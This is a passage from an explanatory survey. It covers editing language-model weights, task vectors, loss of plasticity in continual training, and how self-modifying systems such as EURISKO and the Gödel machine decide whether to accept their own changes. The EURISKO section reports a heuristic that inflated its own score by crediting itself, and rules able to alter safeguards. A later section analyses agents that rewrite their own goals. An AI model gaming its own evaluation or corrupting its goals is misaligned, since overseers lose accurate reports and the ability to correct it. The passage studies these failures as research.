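Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced the breakdown to a feedback loop. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squares of all the entries in W, and likewise for a vector. If C is the identity matrix, a ROME edit gives

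‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖Wk*‖²)/‖k*‖².

In the example, ‖W‖² rises from 2 to 2 + (2 − 1)/1 = 3. The new values are usually longer than the ones they replace, so the matrix grows. With a larger matrix, the search for v* finds even longer values, so the growth compounds. If each edit raised ‖W‖² by 0.1%, 1,000 edits would multiply it by 2.7, and 10,000 edits by about 22,000. Later layers would then receive internal states unlike any in training, which probably explains why unrelated abilities also fail.

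Their remedy, norm-anchor scaling, rescales each new value to the typical length of such values in the unedited model and keeps its direction. If that length were 1 in the example, (1, 1) would become (0.71, 0.71), and ‖W‖² would stay at 2.

Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time and recorded when a combined score for new, rephrased and neighbouring facts first fell to 60 or below. PRUNE and RECT are earlier methods that try to limit the damage from each change:

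| Editing method | Edits before collapse | With norm anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in about 21,000 |

After all 20,877 CounterFact edits, the scores were:

| Llama 3 8B | New facts | New facts, rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| MEMIT | 51% | 51% | 49% |
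| AlphaEdit | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| AlphaEdit with norm anchoring | 98% | 83% | 60% |

The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model gets about half of the questions right by chance. A score near 50% is therefore not a sign of partial success.

Norm anchoring prevented the collapse, and most general language scores held up throughout the series, though the model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. Damage to neighbouring facts remained large, at 30 points. The benefit also varied by model. With Qwen2.5-7B, anchoring raised AlphaEdit's score on new facts from 85% to 90% but lowered its score on rephrased ones from 58% to 55%.

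### Tests closer to real use

Choosing the likelier of two answers is easier than answering a question. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, looked for the effect of such shortcuts in the usual tests. They built QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary factual questions and edited models to correct answers they had got wrong. They then scored the same edits in two ways:

| | Usual editing tests | Realistic tests |
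|---|---|---|
| Question | The same wording as in the edit | With instructions added, as in ordinary use |
| While the model answers | It receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer | It continues from its own tokens |
| End of the answer | Cut to the length of the correct answer | Where the model would naturally stop |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another model judges the whole answer |

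One question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married. In the usual test, the model receives "Horacio" even if it would have written another name, and only has to add "Coppola".

Six editing methods, tested on three models with one edit at a time, averaged about 96% in the usual tests and 39% in the realistic ones. Scores on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main reason. Much of the drop came from letting the models finish their answers. An edited model would often give the right answer and then repeat it endlessly or add something false. A company could cut off the repetitions, but false additions would be harder to filter out.

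After 1,000 sequential edits, the average accuracy on edited questions under realistic testing was about 9%. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 0.1% and MEMIT zero. A form of fine-tuning scored highest, at 22.9%, but the model kept only 0.4% of its unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers but got only 2.2% of the edited questions right.

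MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch. Developers could keep a list of corrections and apply them all to the original model again whenever the list changes, but no method exceeded 30% on 1,000 facts in the batch tests. Yang and colleagues did not include AlphaEdit among their six methods, and norm anchoring did not appear until 2026. Until someone tests AlphaEdit with norm anchoring under realistic conditions, the 98% in Liu and colleagues' results is weak evidence that an edited model would answer customers correctly.

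An edit can also damage the way a model works out its answers. *CRANE* (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning about images in a fixed format. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (which trains a substitute set of weights), none of the model's answers followed the format, compared with 85.5% when the new fact was put in the prompt instead. Testing only the corrected fact can therefore miss the loss of a skill. All three methods change weights through training, so the result doesn't show what ROME or AlphaEdit would do.

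### Ripple effects

If a language model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and stop listing it among Seattle's landmarks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. It tested prominent editing methods and found that they often failed to change the related facts consistently.

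The formula for ROME suggests why an edit may not carry over to related facts. A change spreads according to the overlap between keys, and two facts can depend on each other without having similar keys. A question about Seattle's most famous landmark starts from a different subject than the edited fact, so it can still retrieve the old answer. Meng and colleagues note that correcting a fact in both directions requires two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" must be edited separately.

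An edit can miss facts that should change, and similar keys can spread it to facts it shouldn't affect. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also uses "ripple effects" for these unwanted changes and attributes them mainly to correlations between internal states.

An edit to the key for "electronics" might not apply the refund rule to a question about headphones, and it might change the answer for some other category of goods. Developers would have to make and test separate edits for many products, whereas they could write the whole rule once in a record in external memory.

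### Rules and reasoning

An edited rule has to hold in cases that nobody listed when making the edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this with 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule had to stay consistent across its formula, its description in words and concrete instances. The paper located formulas and descriptions mainly in earlier layers and instances more in the middle ones, so changing one layer, or one block of neighbouring layers, could not reliably change the whole rule.

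The paper's own method edits several separate parts of the network. On four models with six to eight billion weights, it beat the best earlier method by an average of 50.2 percentage points on understanding the rule and 13.9 points on applying it to instances. This is good evidence that rules need a different kind of edit from single facts. The smaller gain on instances suggests that explaining an edited rule is easier for a model than using it.

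Changing how a model reasons is harder still. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) studies this with propositional logic, where a model must decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some premises. A successful edit has to correct a pattern of inference across all subject matter, not just in a single puzzle, and leave every answer that was already correct unchanged.

### Task vectors

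A skill without a key to look up can still leave a trace in the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model on the skill and subtract the old weights from the new ones. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the difference a task vector:

τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights.

Adding it to a model of the same design gives

new weights = old weights + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. If λ is 1 and the starting point is the original model, the result is simply the fine-tuned model. Adding several task vectors can combine skills, and subtracting one can weaken an unwanted behaviour.

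Task vectors can also form analogies. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula τ(A) + τ(B) − τ(C). Suppose the refund company has a task vector for judging defects in English but no French cases. It could add the vector for ordinary French conversation and subtract the one for ordinary English conversation, hoping to get a model that judges defects in French.

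The two-weight model shows why adding task vectors can go wrong. It starts at (1, 1), and training on task B moves it to (3, 1), so B's task vector is (2, 0). Suppose the right answer for task A is now 4 instead of 2. Training on A alone raises both weights equally, to (2, 2), so A's task vector is (1, 1). Adding both vectors to the starting weights gives (4, 2), where the output for B is 4 instead of 3 and the output for A is 6 instead of 4. Both outputs are too high because each vector also reduces the other task's error. The weights (3, 1) would solve both tasks, but lowering λ can't fix both outputs, since B needs a λ of 2/3 and A needs 1/2.

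Task vectors interfere with one another in large models too. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) uses separately fine-tuned models as the benchmark for a combined model, and argues that current ways of combining vectors have not reached their full potential. A task vector also contains whatever else changed during fine-tuning. If training on refund cases made the assistant's answers shorter, adding the vector to another model may shorten that model's answers as well.

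Subtraction needs a similar check. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) measured how far a model's accuracy on an unwanted task could fall while the model kept at least 95% of its performance on a control task. This is a sensible test, but one control task can't cover everything a model does.

### Editing a skill without training

Task vectors still require a training run for each skill. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a case that required none. A model with 27 billion weights looked for the causes of its own failures and changed the weights responsible, without using gradients. It then did significantly better on 490 held-out problems, answering each eight times, with no new prompt or extra computation per answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that editing weights can improve an ability as well as replace a fact.

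An edit can raise a model's score without repairing a skill, for example by making all its outputs more or less predictable or by making it stop reasoning sooner. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), which asked a model to repair another network's weights, prohibited such edits. The editing model could not alter the input embedding or output layer, multiply a whole matrix by a constant, or make the network end its reasoning early regardless of the problem.

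In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), tiny edits stopped a small model from getting caught in loops while it reasoned. A model that escapes its loops will finish more answers and may get more of them right, even if it has learned no new way to solve a problem. To tell whether an edit improved the model's problem-solving or only stopped the loops, developers can compare results on just the problems that the model finished both before and after the edit. As after any revision, they also need to test the model on held-out tasks of other kinds.

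## Keeping a network able to learn after many revisions

Every method described so far aims to protect what a model already does. Repeated training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. The refund assistant has forgotten something if it gives wrong delivery times after training on defect cases, but it has lost plasticity if it would learn less from the same cases in its fortieth round of training than in its first. A remedy for one fault may not help with the other, or may make it worse.

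### Learning 2,000 pairs of pictures

The best-known large demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) published in *Nature*. They took 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired them at random. For each pair, such as cats and houses, they trained the same network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 new ones. They then moved on to the next pair and didn't retest the network on earlier ones. The pairs don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

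The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The linear network started afresh on every task, so its score could not decline. A deep network that only matches it no longer benefits from its extra layers. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports 89% for an early task and 77% for the 2,000th.

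In a second test, a network learned 100 image classes, five at a time, and kept training on all the earlier classes. Dohare and colleagues compared it with new networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The old network was ahead at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Even complete replay of old data therefore doesn't prevent loss of plasticity.

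In the third test, a simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use on language models, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, it improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. Such experiments usually stop at three million steps, which may be why the problem had attracted little attention. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse at constant friction to both faults, since the robot lost a good way of walking and then failed to relearn it.

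### Dead units, large weights and similar features

A new network and one that has learned 2,000 tasks differ only in their weights. Dohare and colleagues found three changes in the weights that accompany the loss of the ability to learn.

The first is that units stop responding. Take a single unit with the output

v · max(0, w·x),

where x is always positive. If training pushes w down to −1, the unit gives zero for every input. The gradient for v is the error times zero, and the gradient for w is also zero because the function is flat there. However large the error, gradient descent can no longer change either weight. In a test with 800 versions of the shuffled digits, up to a quarter of the units died this way. Abbas et al. (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also linked shrinking gradients to reduced activity. They gave each unit two outputs, max(0,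 z) and max(0, −z), so that one of them responds whether z is positive or negative, and this helped the network keep learning.

The second change is that the weights grow, which can make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the learning rate must stay below 2/100 to keep training stable in the first direction, so each step removes less than 2% of the error in the second.

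The third is that the units' outputs become more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along its k-th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the layer gives the next task little more than a single feature to build on.

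These changes explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without clearly worsening the three measures. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) also found several independent mechanisms, and no remedy that targeted only one of them worked in every case.

### Continual backpropagation

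Backpropagation is the usual way of calculating gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of renewal to each training step:

1. Update the weights as usual.
2. Update a usefulness score for every hidden unit:

   new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.

3. Find the units that have gone a set number of steps without replacement. Only these are eligible.
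4. Multiply their number by a tiny replacement rate and add the result to a running total for the layer. When the total passes 1, pick the eligible unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the total.
5. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

For a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the step adds 0.01 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.015 to its score. A dead unit outputs 0, so the step adds nothing to its score, however large its weights are. The zero outgoing weights in step 5 keep the new unit from disturbing the network before it has learned something, and the age limit gives it time to learn. In the test with 100 classes, the replacement rate was 0.00001, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 steps.

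The method did best on the picture pairs and entirely prevented the loss of learning ability in the 100-class test. Combined with slight weight decay, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction.

But the method may make forgetting worse, because its score reflects only current data. Units that matter only for questions about Christmas returns could score low all summer and be among the first it replaces. Dohare and colleagues say the method doesn't address forgetting, and suggest a longer-term score that also counts past usefulness.

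### Weight decay, noise and resets

Weight decay is a simpler method that prevents the growth described above by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. On the picture pairs, it kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The walking robot needed such strong decay that it never found the best ways of walking. Decay can also erode old abilities. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that training on the current data doesn't otherwise change loses 0.01% per step, or almost two-thirds of its value in 10,000 steps.

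Shrink and Perturb combines weight decay with small random changes to the weights, which can revive dead units. It almost eliminated the loss of the ability to learn on shuffled digits, but too much noise made that loss worse, and too little had no effect.

A full reset restores a network's ability to learn by discarding everything it has learned. On the picture pairs, a reset network ended up only slightly less accurate than one trained with continual backpropagation, but it needed about 125 passes through the data instead of 10. Resetting a language model discards much more learning. *FIRE* (2026) tested resets during continued pre-training and found that a fully reset model did not outperform one that had kept its weights, even though the model that kept its weights had already lost some plasticity.

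| Method | Effect on learning new tasks | Effect on old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Doesn't prevent loss of plasticity | Protects what it rehearses, and sometimes more |
| Freezing or penalising changes to weights | Leaves less room to learn | Protects them |
| Weight decay | Helps, but too much holds learning back | Can erode what current data doesn't use |
| Shrink and Perturb | Helps if the noise is well chosen | Noise disturbs useful weights too |
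| Continual backpropagation | Best in Dohare and colleagues' main tests | May erase units that only old tasks need |
| Full reset | Restores it | Erases them |

### Language models trained on eight languages in turn

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study with large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tested smaller models, with 5 to 314 million weights outside the token embeddings. They trained the models on five billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

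Training on other languages can help with Vietnamese, and the larger models improved at first. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese less well. This started after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. A formula fitted to the results puts the start at

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T the number of five-billion-token tasks. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

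The formula marks the point where a model learns Vietnamese best, so a model trained slightly past that point may still learn it better than it did after the first cycle. Some commercial models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, far more than the 1,800 the formula gives for a billion weights, and developers still fine-tune small, heavily trained models successfully. The experiment is good evidence of a gradual decline in small language models, but it doesn't show that large ones become unable to learn.

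Three of the models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language were not the sole cause. The 27-million-weight model did take longer to return to its initial level, however, at 475 billion tokens compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The models declined even though Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used layer normalisation and weight decay in all of them, a remedy that Lyle et al. had found highly effective. The weight decay was set to the common value of 0.1.

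The internal signs were also less reliable than in the earlier networks. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. In the 12-million-weight model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model kept getting worse at learning.

### Heavily trained models that are harder to fine-tune

Long pre-training can also make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. They call this "catastrophic overtraining". They did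 not find it in a model with seven billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that a longer-trained model loses more ability when its weights change by the same amount. They prove this for a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose a weak feature has strength 1 in the pre-training data and 2.5 in the fine-tuning data. If pre-training stops before the network learns the feature, its strength in the network stays at 0 during fine-tuning, and the squared error on the old data is (0 − 1)² = 1. If pre-training continues until the network learns it, fine-tuning moves the strength from 1 to 2.5 and the error is (2.5 − 1)² = 2.25, so the extra pre-training makes the final model worse at its original task.

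In this example, only the longer-trained network can learn the new strength, so it is the more plastic one. This fits Rofin, Varre and Flammarion's view in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) that overtrained models learn and forget more readily. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead classify overtraining as loss of plasticity. Most of Springer and colleagues' evidence concerns forgetting and supports the first view. However, some of their small models also did worse on the new task after very long pre-training, even with a learning rate chosen for that task, so overtraining can involve both forgetting and loss of plasticity.

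Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility largely to lowering the learning rate near the end of pre-training. A high rate keeps a model out of regions where the loss curves steeply, because training is unstable there. Once the rate drops, the model can settle in such a region, where a small change to its weights does more damage. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, forgetting increased sharply when the rate began to fall. But Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their controlled runs, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. The length of training seems to matter too, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

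Developers of base models can reduce the problem in advance. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 50 billion further tokens with a method that favours flatter regions. At each step, the method calculates the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The model scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2), but forgot 31% less when fine-tuned on mathematics. It did not forget less when fine-tuned on a music dataset.

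Stronger weight decay during pre-training can help a model learn from later training. Han, Bordt and colleagues tested models with up to four billion weights in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). In their most heavily trained model, a decay of 0.1 gave the best base model, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Developers who choose a base model by its score before fine-tuning may therefore choose the wrong one.

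### Noticing the problem and going back

A company can't diagnose loss of plasticity from disappointing results on its latest revision, because the latest task may simply be harder. The Vietnamese test is easy to adapt:

1. Choose a task that is unrelated to any planned revision, with separate training and test examples.
2. Every few revisions, train a copy of the current model on it for a fixed number of steps, record the test loss along the way, and discard the copy.
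3. Do the same with a copy of the original model.
4. Repeat both at several learning rates, and check what each copy has forgotten.

If the current model learns more slowly at every learning rate, it has probably lost plasticity. If it learns well but loses old abilities, the problem is forgetting, and replay or a lower learning rate should help. If it learns well only without replay, it may have no spare capacity. Small differences are weak evidence, because the most recent training also affects the result. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' tests, models learned Vietnamese better right after training on English than right after training on Japanese.

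The refund company's model will probably start forgetting long before it loses its ability to learn. Fifty of Cho and colleagues' small updates, at 64 steps each, would take 3,200 steps, about a third of the number Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues spent on one language in one cycle. Dohare and colleagues also expect little benefit from plasticity-preserving methods when a model is fine-tuned only a few times. However, none of these studies tested a large language model through hundreds of small revisions.

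Restarting from the original model makes sense if that model clearly learns the test task better than the current one and the company has kept the training examples from all its revisions. The company must first remove outdated examples. It can then train the original model once on the rest, mixed together, so that later revisions no longer overwrite earlier ones. Fifty revisions of 1,000 examples each make only 50,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with pre-training. If the two models learn equally well and the current one still passes its tests on old abilities, a restart would bring little benefit, and the company would have to test the whole assistant again.

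A company choosing among several saved versions of a base model should fine-tune each one briefly before deciding. A version from before the learning rate dropped may be the best choice, even if it scores lower before fine-tuning.

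## Deciding whether a system may replace part of itself

When developers revise the refund assistant, people outside the model decide whether to keep the result. A system that revises itself needs a rule for accepting its own changes. It could require a proof that a change will help, or it could try the change and measure what happens. A proof would give more certainty, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large learned network. Testing works on almost any system, but a change that doesn't help can still score well by luck.

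### EURISKO

One of the earliest well-documented cases, EURISKO, relied on testing. Douglas Lenat developed the program at Stanford from 1976. It consisted of heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it". Lenat's earlier program AM had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

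EURISKO treated its rules, called heuristics, like any other concept, so rules could examine, copy and change rules. Each had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with its record. In an example from Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), one rule proposed generalising another, H12, and EURISKO replaced an AND with an OR in the quick check for whether H12 might apply. The new version passed this check much more often but was relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a condition. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept two.

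This kind of testing failed when a rule could influence its own score. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Such faults were hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have altered any safeguard in it. Lenat finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify.

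Another new rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted. Lenat calls this lucky, since the program could have lost much of what it had learned if it had deleted the heuristics in a different order.

The size of a change also mattered. Lenat had hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, but its attempts always caused bugs. Changes to heuristics were mostly useless while each heuristic consisted of long blocks of code. After he divided the blocks into labelled parts of about three lines instead of 60, many more changes worked.

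EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. It tested designs in simulated battles and won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

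Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the loopholes counted as successes. He also read EURISKO's rules after about every 12 hours of running, removed the bad ones and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the first win, so EURISKO is weak evidence that a program can supervise its own revision.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. The machine is a theoretical design. It starts with a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, which usually gives the total reward that the machine can expect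 over the rest of its life. It then works like this:

1. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and propose rewrites of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that

   expected utility if the machine runs the rewrite at time t > expected utility if it does not.

3. If it finds one before time t, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

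The comparison also covers later rewrites, because a machine that waits keeps searching and may find a better one. The proof must therefore show that running the rewrite now yields more reward than waiting. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 5 units of reward a day. Rewrite A would raise this to 10, and in five days the proof searcher would find rewrite B, which raises it to 12. Waiting for B yields 5 × 5 + 95 × 12 = 1,165 units. If A deletes the proof searcher, running A now yields only 100 × 10 = 1,000, so the claim the machine must prove is false. If A keeps the searcher and B remains available, running A now yields 5 × 10 + 95 × 12 = 1,190, so the claim is true.

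A rewrite that helps for a week and then leads the machine to ruin itself fails for the same reason. Schmidhuber applies the rule to the utility function too. The machine may replace it only if the replacement is better according to the old function, so it can't adopt one that gives huge rewards for nothing.

The Gödel machine's rewrites are "globally optimal", as Schmidhuber calls them, only if its axioms are consistent, and only relative to the world those axioms describe. The machine also can't adopt any improvement that it can't prove useful in the time available, including some that it could never prove useful.

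The search is also extremely slow. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs in proportion to their probability. A program of 50 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search would take around 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's guarantee about the speed of the initial search ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps.

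Learned networks pose a further difficulty. To accept new weights for the refund assistant, the machine would need axioms about what customers will write, a formal definition of a good answer, and a theorem about the combined effect of billions of weights. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probability and lets the machine use its observations in proofs. It could therefore run the old and new weights on sample cases and prove that the new ones are probably better, assuming that future cases resemble the sample. But such a proof amounts to a test with its assumptions stated, and it would also have to cover the effects of later rewrites, for which there are no sample cases.

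Proof is more practical for small pieces of ordinary code. If the refund function takes one of six product types and an age from 0 to 59 days, it has only 360 possible inputs. Developers can prove that the function follows the rule by checking every one.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited time, a system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that works the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents with similar goals, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

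The agent has a set of axioms and rules of proof, T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance. If it could, it would gain little from building a more capable successor. It knows only that T will have proved each action safe.
2. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action.
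3. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.
4. So if T could justify the step for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, and the agent's safety rule would be worthless.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". If we add "S is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove S, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system itself is consistent. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T already proves S, so T proves S.

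The agent can't prove that its successor is safe using the same axioms, T, that the successor uses, even if the successor is safe. An agent with an extra axiom, stating that everything T proves is true, could approve a successor that uses T. That successor could not approve another that uses T, so each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites, which it would accept based on proofs it hasn't seen yet. A rewrite that only speeds up the problem solver may avoid this difficulty. If the later rewrites would be the same with or without the speedup, the machine can compare the two futures without evaluating those rewrites.

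One reply is to prevent the system from modifying its proof checker, as with Lenat's protected code. It then never has to prove that the checker is reliable, because the system's designers have already decided to trust it. But the system can't improve the checker, and the designers may be wrong to trust it.

A more technical reply, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed strength of each generation's system with a variable. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses this approach, which lets an agent always approve another of its kind but reduces what the agents can prove. The author later reported an error in the post's own extension of the method.

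The most promising reply drops the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. That alone doesn't show that such agents would leave themselves unchanged, so the paper sketches proofs for agents that maximize expected utility according to their initial beliefs. In the first proof, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. It then has no reason to prefer changing itself, provided that its environment rewards only what it does, not how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision.

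In the second proof, the agent decides case by case, which can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button, twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and gives up the chance of $10. The proof therefore assumes that problems like this don't arise, which Demski and colleagues themselves call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

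The Löbian obstacle limits agents that act only on proofs. Learned networks don't make decisions this way, so the obstacle is a weak reason to doubt that they can revise themselves.

### When an agent would keep its goals

A system can also pass its own acceptance rule by changing what counts as success. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that whether an ideal agent would rewrite its own utility function, if it could, depends on how it evaluates the future.

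Suppose the refund assistant's goal is to resolve claims correctly, and it can expect to resolve 80 of the next 100. A rewrite would give it a new goal that counts every claim as resolved. With nothing left to work for, it would then resolve only 30 correctly. The three kinds of agent in the paper would compare the options like this:

| Kind of agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee its changed behaviour? | Value without the rewrite | Value with the rewrite |
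|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Yes | 80 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | No | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | Its current goal | Yes | 80 | 30 |

The hedonistic agent corrupts its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might accept the rewrite by chance or for some trivial benefit. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents. The Gödel machine is a realistic agent because it judges a new utility function by the old one.

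The result assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, that it knows what each modification will do, and that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. A language model has no explicit utility function, so the proof doesn't predict what it would do. The proof still gives designers of an acceptance rule a reason to score every candidate by the old standard and to include in that score the behaviour that follows the change. "Harmless" means harmless by the agent's current goal, so if its designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent has reason to keep that goal too.

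### The best of 200 worthless changes

In practice, systems that revise themselves rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses benchmark scores in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required before making a change. This is risky because a system can propose changes much faster than people can, and the more changes it tries, the more likely it is that one will score well by luck.

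Suppose a system succeeds at 50% of its tasks and proposes 200 changes, none of which has any effect. It tests each one on 200 fresh tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A single worthless change will usually score between 46% and 54%. But the best of 200 such scores lies, on average, about 2.75 standard errors above the true rate. The winner therefore appears to be 9.7 points better than the current version, although nothing has improved.

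The error comes from choosing the highest score and then treating that same score as a fair measurement. It doesn't come from memorised answers, because every task in this example was new. To correct it, the system can retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The winner's expected score is then 50%, and it has only about a one in 20 chance of scoring 5.8 or more points above that. The system must retest only the winner, because if it retests its top 20 and picks the best again, that one will appear about 6.6 points better.

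Repeating the process many times brings back the risk of accepting a worthless change. If a system retests one worthless winner in each of 50 rounds and accepts any gain of at least 5.8 points, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of those winners. The system also needs new tasks for each round, since a test set it keeps reusing is no longer held out.

### Paired comparisons

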